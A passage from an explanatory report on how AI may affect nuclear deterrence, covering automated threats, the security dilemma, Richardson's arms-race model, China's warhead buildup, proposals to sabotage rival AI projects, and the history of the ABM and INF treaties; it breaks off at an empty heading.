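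The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they became less willing to act even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Automation might also give politicians a better excuse for backing down. A survey of 117 people cannot show what a cabinet would do when it had its own intelligence and could consult its allies.

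A 12-point change in the estimated chance of a nuclear attack matters only to a government that is already close to backing down. Suppose a government would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear attack and gain 300 by intervening. It should intervene as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 30 percent. If automation raises its estimate from 20 to 32 percent, it backs down. If intervening were worth 500, it would still intervene at 32 percent.

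### Obedience and tied hands

If a leader can order an AI to stop, a rival may doubt this kind of threat because it expects a cancellation at the last moment. To make the threat more credible, the leader can tell the system to ignore later orders, destroy the means of cancelling, or have it fire before anyone could react. Obedience alone does not determine whether the leader's earlier or later wishes should count. If a leader gives an irrevocable order on Monday and regrets it on Tuesday, a system that fires on Wednesday is still doing what its authorised operator intended when giving the order.

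The rival still has to believe that the system is on and that nobody can stop it. In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, which real agencies might be unable to do. Partial belief could still be enough. Suppose a rival thinks a leader would carry out the threat 20 percent of the time and an automated system 90 percent of the time. If it sees an 18 percent chance that the system is in control, its estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out rises from 20 percent to about 33 percent.

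Reliable AI could make automated nuclear threats more attractive by reducing the risk of a launch when the rival has done nothing. Respondents in the first public sample thought a mistaken launch was 13 points more likely with automation, and that fear might discourage a leader from using it. The MPs' answers showed no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz add that fear of an accident could help the state making the threat, because it gives the other side another reason to back down.

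An automated threat can be more persuasive and still make nuclear war more likely. If rivals defy half of all ordinary threats and leaders carry out 20 percent of those defied, 10 percent of threats lead to nuclear use. With a system that always fires when defied, defiance would have to fall to 10 percent to keep the risk the same. If defiance fell by only 9 points, as support for NATO action did among the MPs, 41 percent of threats would end in nuclear use. Survey opinion doesn't measure the chance that a government will act, but automation would have to frighten rivals far more than it frightened the MPs to make up for the leader's lost chance to back down.

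## How states build and prepare in response to each other

A government needs much less confidence to build weapons than to use them. In the threshold model, a government that saw no risk of attack had to be 95 percent sure of success before a first strike was worthwhile. If a government would lose 1,000 units by being disarmed, and extra missiles costing 20 units would prevent this, building them is worthwhile once it thinks the chance of being disarmed is above 2 percent. AI could therefore start an arms race long before it made a first strike look attractive.

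### The security dilemma

Arms races can begin even if nobody plans to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also cut off a rival's trade and colonies.

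Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. A state has little reason to join an arms race if it can offset each dollar of its rival's offensive spending with less than a dollar spent on defence. In a crisis, a state is tempted to strike first if its existing forces would do better attacking than waiting. The second variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and the forces an aggressor builds give others warning.

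Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". A system that shields cities or destroys an enemy's missiles counts as offensive because it frees its owner to attack without fear of retaliation. Jervis classed submarine-launched missiles as defensive because they could retaliate but could not find other submarines. He also thought they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, but American submarine-launched missiles are now accurate enough to do so.

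### How AI scores on the two variables

The table applies Jervis's variables to the technologies covered so far.

| Use of AI | Which side has the cost advantage? | Can a rival tell it from preparation for a first strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines in the open ocean | The side hiding submarines | Sometimes: a huge sensor network would be visible, but better sonar software would not |
| Finding mobile launchers | The side hiding them in a large, well-defended country; probably the hunter in a small one | Rarely: the same satellites also track tanks and trucks |
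| Undersea drones | The defender, near its own coast | Often: short-range drones near home differ from ones that trail submarines across an ocean |
| Orbital interceptors | The side firing missiles, if its arsenal is intact | No: a shield against a small attack could also stop the survivors of a first strike |

For large nuclear powers, AI does more to make defensive weapons hard to tell from offensive ones than to give attackers an advantage. Hiding forces is still usually cheaper than finding them, but rivals can't inspect a program by satellite or see what its owner has told it to look for. Jervis suggested that a peaceful state could show restraint by giving up anti-submarine weapons, but he recognised that navies also need these weapons to protect shipping, and need the research to learn whether their own submarines are safe. AI adds to this difficulty because software that protects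 a convoy can also help to hunt ballistic missile submarines.

Perfectly obedient AI makes it even harder to distinguish offensive forces from defensive ones. Some of Jervis's examples of defensive forces are armies that would fight badly, or refuse to fight, in a war of conquest. A citizen militia reassures neighbouring states partly because its government can't rely on it to invade them. Controllable AI offers no such reassurance, because it would obey an order to invade as reliably as an order to defend.

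Jervis combines the variables into four worlds. The safest is where defence has the advantage and states can tell it apart from attack. He thought the superpowers would be in this world if they relied on submarines that nobody could find and did not take limited nuclear war seriously. AI is probably moving the large powers towards a world where defence keeps its advantage but intentions are hard to read. Patient governments can avoid arms races there. Small nuclear states could end up in what Jervis calls a "doubly dangerous" world, where attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell the two apart.

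### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. It describes how two countries' levels of arms, x and y, change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure fatigue, the cost and strain that discourage a country from adding to its arsenal. The terms g and h represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

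Arms settle at a stable level when ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. That level is

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 a year, g and h are both 10, and both countries start with no arms.

| Strength of reaction (k = l) | Arms on each side after 5 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 | 49 | 50 |
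| 0.45 | 44 | 126 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 57 | 344 | Grows without limit |

Raising the reaction from 0.3 to 0.45 quadruples the final level, and raising it slightly further removes the limit. After five years, a race that will eventually settle at 200 still looks much like one that will keep growing, so governments would struggle to tell early in a build-up which kind they were in.

AI could make a rival's weapons more threatening, which would raise k and l. It could also make weapons cheaper, as Pimpale expects, which would lower a and b. If k and l are both 0.45, lowering a and b from 0.5 to 0.44 turns a stable race into an unlimited one.

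One nervous country can also raise arms on both sides. If the calmer country's reaction to its rival's arms (k) stays at 0.3 but the nervous country's reaction (l) doubles to 0.6, the calmer country's arms rise from 50 to 114 and the nervous country's from 50 to 157. A state that gains a lead in AI may therefore have to build more arms because its rival is afraid, even if it feels no fear itself.

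Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair among them is stable. In the example, two countries with a reaction of 0.3 settle at 50 each. But if three such countries each react to both of the others, each country's total reaction is 0.6, which exceeds the fatigue of 0.5, so their arms grow without limit. This is a reason to worry about the United States, Russia and China, though real governments don't simply add up their rivals' arsenals.

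### What the model leaves out

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the model fitted this increase very closely, but there were only four data points. Smith adds that exponential growth could equally come from arms industries and politics within each country, or from both sides reacting to someone else.

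Later evidence is weak too. India and Pakistan's military spending between 1962 and 1997 fitted the pattern better than most, but that relationship seems to have ended at about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of this kind is limited.

The basic model leaves out budget limits, allies and negotiation. Richardson said it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model also treats all arms alike. By Jervis's reasoning, a country should hardly react to its rival's submarine-launched missiles if they can't threaten its own submarines. If neither country reacted at all, k and l would be zero, and arms in the example would settle at 20. But governments may still match a rival's numbers because they fear looking weak or want to limit the damage in a war.

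A stable arms race doesn't guarantee stability in a crisis. Two countries could settle at 50 vulnerable missiles each and still both be tempted to strike first. The model is most useful for showing how small changes in fear or cost can have large effects, but it can't predict figures such as the number of warheads China will have in 2035.

### Building against a future capability

In Richardson's model, countries react to the arms their rival has now. Real governments have to look further ahead, because a new missile or submarine can take ten years or more to build. If they wait until a rival can track their forces, they may respond too late.

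Governments arm according to what they expect from technology, and they may be wrong. Jervis describes how European governments before 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage, so they armed heavily and reacted sharply to each other's increases. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored defenders. By contrast, he thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their own bombers and missiles were.

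*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* divides a technology's life into a period when people overrate it, a "trust gap" when they underrate it, and a period when their expectations match its performance. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. The article is about how armed forces judge their own technology, but a government can make the same errors about a rival's. If it overrates a rival's AI, it builds weapons it doesn't need, and it may keep them in service for decades after it learns the truth.

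In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects such pressures to make the next 15 years much more dangerous. He argues that AI will inevitably spill over into nuclear forces, and that no technological advantage will last long because rivals will copy or counter it. The lack of a lasting advantage is reassuring about a disarming strike, but much less so about an arms race, because each counter gives the other side a reason to build again.

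A government that fears for its deterrent has several possible responses, and they affect crises differently:

- **A larger arsenal** makes a first strike harder but may prompt the rival to build more weapons too.
- **Higher alert** is faster and cheaper than building missiles. It protects forces from a surprise attack but increases the risk of a launch by mistake.
- **Anti-satellite weapons** could blind the radar satellites that track mobile launchers. An attack on satellites might also look like the start of a nuclear war, especially if it damaged systems that give warning of missile launches.
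- **New delivery systems** can avoid a particular defence, as Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, would.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a state that feared domination by a rival's AGI might take more extreme steps, such as giving more people authority to launch or building a "dead hand" that fires unless someone regularly cancels the launch. A weak state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, using the damage to the global climate as a deterrent that missile defences could not stop. Goldstein and Salib think such measures would greatly increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised launch. They are also unsure that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, so states might take these risks to guard against a threat that never arises.

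### The record to late 2026

China has expanded its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The report also said that production had slowed. China had previously been adding about 100 warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). To grow from about 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 76 a year.

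The forecast could be wrong in either direction. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) notes that the Pentagon gave no figure for 2025 and quotes General Cotton's remark that China had outpaced every previous American estimate.

China is also preparing to fire more quickly. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, very likely to support what China calls an "early warning counterstrike". According to Erickson (2025), a summary of the Pentagon report's main disclosures, China can detect an intercontinental missile in 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes.

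It is hard to say how much of China's nuclear buildup is due to AI, because the rapid growth began around 2020, before the recent surge in AI, and China's motives remain uncertain. The silos are ambiguous evidence, since a government worried mainly about better tracking might be expected to spend on concealment instead. But a government that had lost faith in hiding its mobile launchers might also choose silos and plan to launch the missiles on warning of an attack. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, according to BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*.

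Russia's new weapons also have older causes. AI may make Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear submarine, more practical without being the reason Russia wanted it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to the perceived weakness of its conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The United States, more confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, chose to design its B-21 bomber for a crew. This contrast fits the article's theory that insecure states take greater risks with automation, but two countries are a small sample.

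American plans likewise predate the current concern about AI. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office expected modernising and operating nuclear forces to cost $1.2 trillion over about 30 years. Kristensen and colleagues report that its latest estimate is $946 billion for 2025 to 2034 alone. Much of the money replaces ageing missiles, submarines and bombers. Other projects add capabilities, including a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile due in the early 2030s and a prototype air-delivered weapon due in 2029.

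Some of these decisions do look like reactions to a rival, and such reactions don't require AI. In a 2026 paper, Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up among the main obstacles to extending New START. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of using the Pentagon's claims as a "pretext" to upgrade its own forces, The Edge Singapore reported. France's planned increase is meant to strengthen the security of other European states.

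AI has a clearer role in the newest American programmes, including the satellites meant to track moving targets and the command software for Golden Dome. If these work, they will give China and Russia a more specific reason to respond. The best evidence of a response to AI would be heavy spending on decoys, radar jamming and unpredictable patrols, which directly counter better sensing. Warhead numbers alone can't show whether a state is responding to AI. Governments may also have longer to respond than the pace of AI research suggests. Perry World House argues that the key factor is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, which it expects to take years rather than months.

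### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A state that expects to fall behind could try to stop its rival's AI before it becomes a military threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence based on this possibility. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for a standoff in which both sides have a secure second strike.

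States would have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project even if AI could be controlled. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could undermine its rivals' security, while a state that lost control could endanger everyone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes ways rivals could intervene, including cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

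The leading state might also attack. Goldstein and Salib suggest a country with AGI could be tempted to use its advantage before others caught up. But they argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". It might win more proxy wars but still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. A lagging state that believed this would have much less reason to risk war over a data centre.

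Leaders' beliefs matter as much to the risk of preventive attack as they do to an arms race. Burdette and Demelash examine what affects the pressure for such an attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

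Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war. A country might also reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and either might attack by mistake. Nuclear deterrence differs because a missile launch is a much clearer event than a gradual improvement in software.

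In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such criticisms by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that the task is to make them less dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for agreeing on limits to sabotage in advance, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter a government, which might doubt that its rival would carry them out or think it could hide its project.

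A state will often do better to protect its own forces than to sabotage its rival. Suppose again that a state would lose 1,000 units if it were disarmed. Sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing this but would provoke retaliation that does 100 units of damage, so it is worthwhile only if the state puts the chance of being disarmed above 20 percent. If the state can spend 20 units on decoys and harder-to-find missiles that remove 80 percent of the danger, it should do that first. The remaining danger would then be too small to justify sabotage, unless the state was certain that its rival would otherwise try to disarm it.

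In 2026, RAND researchers proposed a similar approach, AGI Rideout, for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This option is open mainly to countries with the money and time to adapt. A small nuclear state that couldn't protect its missiles would have the strongest motive for sabotage, but probably the least ability to carry it out.

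## What the ABM and INF Treaties limited, and how they ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 are close precedents for limits on controllable AI. American and Soviet negotiators assumed that missiles and interceptors would do what their owners ordered, and worried about what the owners might order. But the treaties mostly restricted things that satellites could photograph or inspectors could count.

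### The case for limiting defences

In June 1967, at a summit lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to a "bemused" Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive (2021). In the American record, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin blamed the world's tensions on offensive weapons and told President Lyndon Johnson that he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, an early version of the cost-exchange argument. But both men wanted any limits to cover offence as well as defence.

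Five years later, the two governments agreed. The preamble to the ABM Treaty gives two reasons for limiting missile defences: it would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Burr (2001) explains the first reason in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. If both countries had built national defences, each would have wanted more missiles, with several warheads apiece, to get through the other's defences. Those missiles would have been a reason to build more interceptors. Defences could also raise the risk of war, because even a weak one might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

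Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, at first opposed a ban on missile defences. In May 1969, he told Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He also thought a president's resolve in a crisis would probably be affected by how much damage the Soviet Union could do in return. Kissinger was thinking about bargaining in a crisis, but a Soviet official who read his memo would have had good reason to build more missiles.

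### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences but let each side protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

One hundred interceptors were too few to threaten either side's second strike. The United States had 656 launch tubes on submarines in 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Even if every Soviet interceptor had worked and every American missile had carried only one warhead, the interceptors could have stopped fewer than a sixth of the submarine missiles.

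Other rules made it hard to expand a small defence quickly. Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly or fired several interceptors at once, and neither could supply missile defences to its allies. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The aim was to "decrease the pressures of technological change", according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A ban on deployment alone would have let a country finish the technical work and then leave the treaty.

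Air defence missiles and early-warning radars were more difficult, because a country could adapt them for missile defence. The negotiators dealt with this by restricting features that the other side could observe:

- **Location and direction.** New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.
- **Size.** The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty limit most large electronically steered radars by multiplying their average power in watts by their antenna area in square metres. The product could not exceed three million. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt.
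- **Testing.** Neither side could test other missiles or radars "in an ABM mode". The American delegation gave the example of firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a long-range missile.

Each country checked the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other remote sensors. Both promised not to interfere with these or hide violations from them, and a joint commission discussed anything ambiguous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, testified that he would choose such methods over on-site inspection, which could raise ambiguities of its own.

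### Agreed Statement D

The negotiators also had to decide whether to limit technologies that did not exist yet. In 1971, the Pentagon's representatives thought it unwise to restrict future weapons such as lasers. Smith wanted to cover every conceivable system because he worried that the two sides might think they had limited missile defence when they had limited only launchers, interceptors and radars. Kissinger preferred to wait, since futuristic systems would not be an operational problem until the 1980s.

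Nixon chose a compromise. He told his delegation to seek a ban on all space-based and mobile defences, and on deploying fixed defences that used new devices. Research on fixed, land-based lasers could continue. The delegation was also to avoid "detailed discussion" of future systems, to keep the Soviets from noticing how interested the United States was in them.

The result was Agreed Statement D, which applied if either country created a defence "based on other physical principles" with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. Specific limits on such systems would then be "subject to discussion" and agreement, so either country could block them.

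In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against a massive Soviet attack partly with weapons in space. Two years later, his administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed more than earlier governments had thought. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, found three possible readings, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. On the narrow reading, the ban on space-based and mobile systems covered every technology. On the broad reading, which Sofaer favoured, countries could test systems based on new physical principles but not deploy them. The third reading would have allowed deployment too.

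The legal case for the broad reading rested on Agreed Statement D. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) argues that the statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty's definitions already covered future technology. But the narrow reading also gives the statement a purpose, to explain what should happen when research on fixed lasers succeeds. The treaty's wording supports the narrow reading too, because it defines a missile defence by what it does and describes it as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. So do Nixon's instructions, although his order to avoid detailed discussion left the American side with a less detailed record of what it had agreed with the Soviet Union.

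Smith complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, and several European allies objected. Secretary of State George Shultz then said the United States would keep to the narrow reading, though it considered the broad one fully justified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. The Soviet Union proposed a list of devices that neither side would put in space, but the Federation of American Scientists reported that American negotiators had instructions not to explore a compromise. The Clinton administration later restored the narrow reading.

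### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union's best-known violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, that faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet armed forces needed to cover the approaches from the north-east, but building at a legal site such as Norilsk would have meant working in harsh weather, far from suitable roads or railways. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon cites two former Soviet experts who say that the Soviet Union chose the site because it cost less. Soviet officials claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, which would have exempted it from the size limit.

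*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a secret CIA report from June 1986, which concluded that the radar would fill a gap in early warning and that its builders had chosen the site to save money. This was more accurate than the view of American hardliners, who thought the radar was evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. In December 1986, a Soviet official named Vitaly Katayev admitted in an internal note that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. In 1987, the Soviet government let visiting members of Congress and their companions take more than 1,000 photographs of it.

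Soviet ministers considered trading the radar for an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The United States insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar and said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" otherwise, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets began dismantling it the next year, which cleared the way for a treaty on long-range weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

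The rule about location worked because nobody had to prove what the radar was for. The treaty prohibited this radar because it might have helped a Soviet missile defence, even though its real purpose was probably harmless. This was a drawback, since better early warning makes a mistaken launch less likely.

### The American withdrawal

In the 1990s, the United States wanted better defences against short-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but it was less clear whether it allowed faster interceptors, which might also work against long-range missiles. Russia and the United States negotiated a dividing line but let each country judge whether its own faster interceptors complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

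President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty in six months. The treaty allowed this if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a country's supreme interests. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups. In 1972 the American delegation had warned that the United States could leave for a different reason, if there was no fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. No such agreement was in force by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years.

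In 2001, President Vladimir Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia because Russia could already penetrate missile defences (Putin 2001, in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*). By 2020, he was saying that the withdrawal had forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons, because American defences could have made its whole nuclear force obsolete. *21 Years Ago Today* (2022) quotes this later claim sympathetically, but also notes that the Soviet Union had experimented with hypersonic weapons late in the Cold War. Putin's 2001 and 2020 statements are hard to reconcile, and he had political reasons for both.

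The United States now has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the ABM Treaty allowed at one site. They would still violate the treaty, because they defend the whole country and are based in places it did not permit. The treaty also banned the development of orbital interceptors, so those planned for Golden Dome would have been illegal years before the flight tests due in 2027.

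### Whether limiting defences worked

Kissinger's prediction that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to build offensive weapons did not clearly come true. A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, but both countries fitted more warheads to each missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* points out that their warhead totals rose for years afterwards. The totals might have risen faster if each side had faced a national defence, but this cannot be tested.

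The treaty's end didn't have the opposite effect either. Russia had threatened to leave START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty, but it stayed when the United States did so. This was a mild test of the theory because the new American defence was small and aimed mainly at countries such as North Korea. A large defence in orbit would test it more severely.

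Cost and technical failure explain much of the restraint in missile defence in the 1970s. American officials estimated in 1971 that, in the worst attack they expected in 1979, a four-site defence would save only about ten more silo missiles than no defence. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had scaled back its Moscow defence because a determined attack could overwhelm it. Congress refused to pay for a site in Washington and then closed the one at Grand Forks. The original treaty allowed both sites, so its limit had little direct effect on what the United States built.

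The ABM Treaty had more effect once the technology improved. Paul Nitze, a senior adviser on arms control, describes in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* how the SDI programme designed two space experiments to comply with the narrow reading of the treaty. The Bush administration postponed tests in 2001 that might have broken the treaty, then withdrew because it could not build the defences it wanted under the treaty's terms. But the treaty did not stop research. American spending on missile defence grew steadily through the 1990s, and Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, argues that Soviet work on defences had barely slowed since 1972.

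Reagan's supporters argued that missile defences could improve stability. If both countries could stop nearly every missile, neither would gain by striking first, and both could reduce their arsenals. Reagan offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union. But a partly finished shield would increase the temptation to strike first, and only a nearly perfect one would remove it. Two rivals would therefore have to build their defences at nearly the same speed and trust each other while they did so.

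The ABM Treaty therefore deserves modest credit. It probably did little to hold back defences that neither side could have made to work, and more to delay weapons in space. It also formally signalled to each government that the other accepted being vulnerable, which mattered for later cuts, though nobody can measure how much.

### Missiles ten minutes away

The INF Treaty dealt with missiles that could reach their targets very quickly. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km. NATO responded in 1979 by offering negotiations and planning to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, according to the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

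The Pershing II alarmed Moscow because of its speed. Over short distances, where the curve of the Earth matters little, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path flies for about

T = √(2R / g)

where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile fired from West Germany at a target 1,700 km away would arrive in just under 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for a missile from the United States. As in the earlier example of an American president under attack, that would probably be too little time to order retaliation before the missile landed, however carefully NATO controlled it.

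Negotiations began in 1981, but Soviet diplomats walked out two years later, just before the American missiles arrived. The two governments resumed talks in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not restrict missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

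Because the ban was total, inspectors who found one missile of a banned type would not need to count the rest. The treaty treated every missile of a type alike, so a country could not claim that some were harmless. It defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which its owner had tested it, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The treaty was the first in which the superpowers agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals and to abolish a whole category of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

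### Inspectors at the factory gate

INF inspectors worked inside the other country, whereas the ABM Treaty had relied on watching from a distance. According to the official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the United States could inspect 130 Soviet sites and the Soviet Union could inspect 31 American ones. The two countries could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first full year. In 1987, the 35 members of an earlier agreement on military exercises had carried out five inspections in total. Early American estimates were that the INF work would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

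Inspectors first checked each side's declared missiles, then watched their destruction and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year during the first three years, and both used all 60. Up to 30 inspectors from each side could also live beside one factory in the other country and watch its gates around the clock. The Soviet team went to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, and the American team went to the missile factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals. The inspectors in Utah checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

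INF Treaty inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how specialists developed equipment to measure the neutrons coming from a missile. The readings differed because the two types carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could identify a missile without taking it apart.

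### The alleged violation and the end in 2019

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after 13 years. Each country then had to rely on its own intelligence again.

In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and details of its attempts to hide the programme. Russia insisted that the missile's range was legal.

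The INF Treaty's rules made disputes over a cruise missile's range hard to settle. An outsider can't see how far a cruise missile would fly on a full tank. The treaty also allowed countries to test sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from special fixed launchers on land, so a long flight from a test site did not prove a violation. Continued inspections might not have helped much, because they covered only declared and formerly declared sites.

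The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019 and withdrew that August. Russia also suspended its participation, and doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* dates its final withdrawal to August 2025. China was never a party to the treaty, which would have banned its 300 intermediate-range launchers.

Krepon compares the 9M729 with the Krasnoyarsk radar because Russia gave an unconvincing explanation for each. He speculates that Russian generals wanted to recover weapons they thought Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, had given away. Gorbachev had dismantled the radar because he wanted another treaty. By 2019 Putin had no comparable reason to give up the missile, and the Trump administration was willing to leave the INF Treaty, so better evidence of the violation would probably not have saved it.

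### How much credit the INF Treaty deserves

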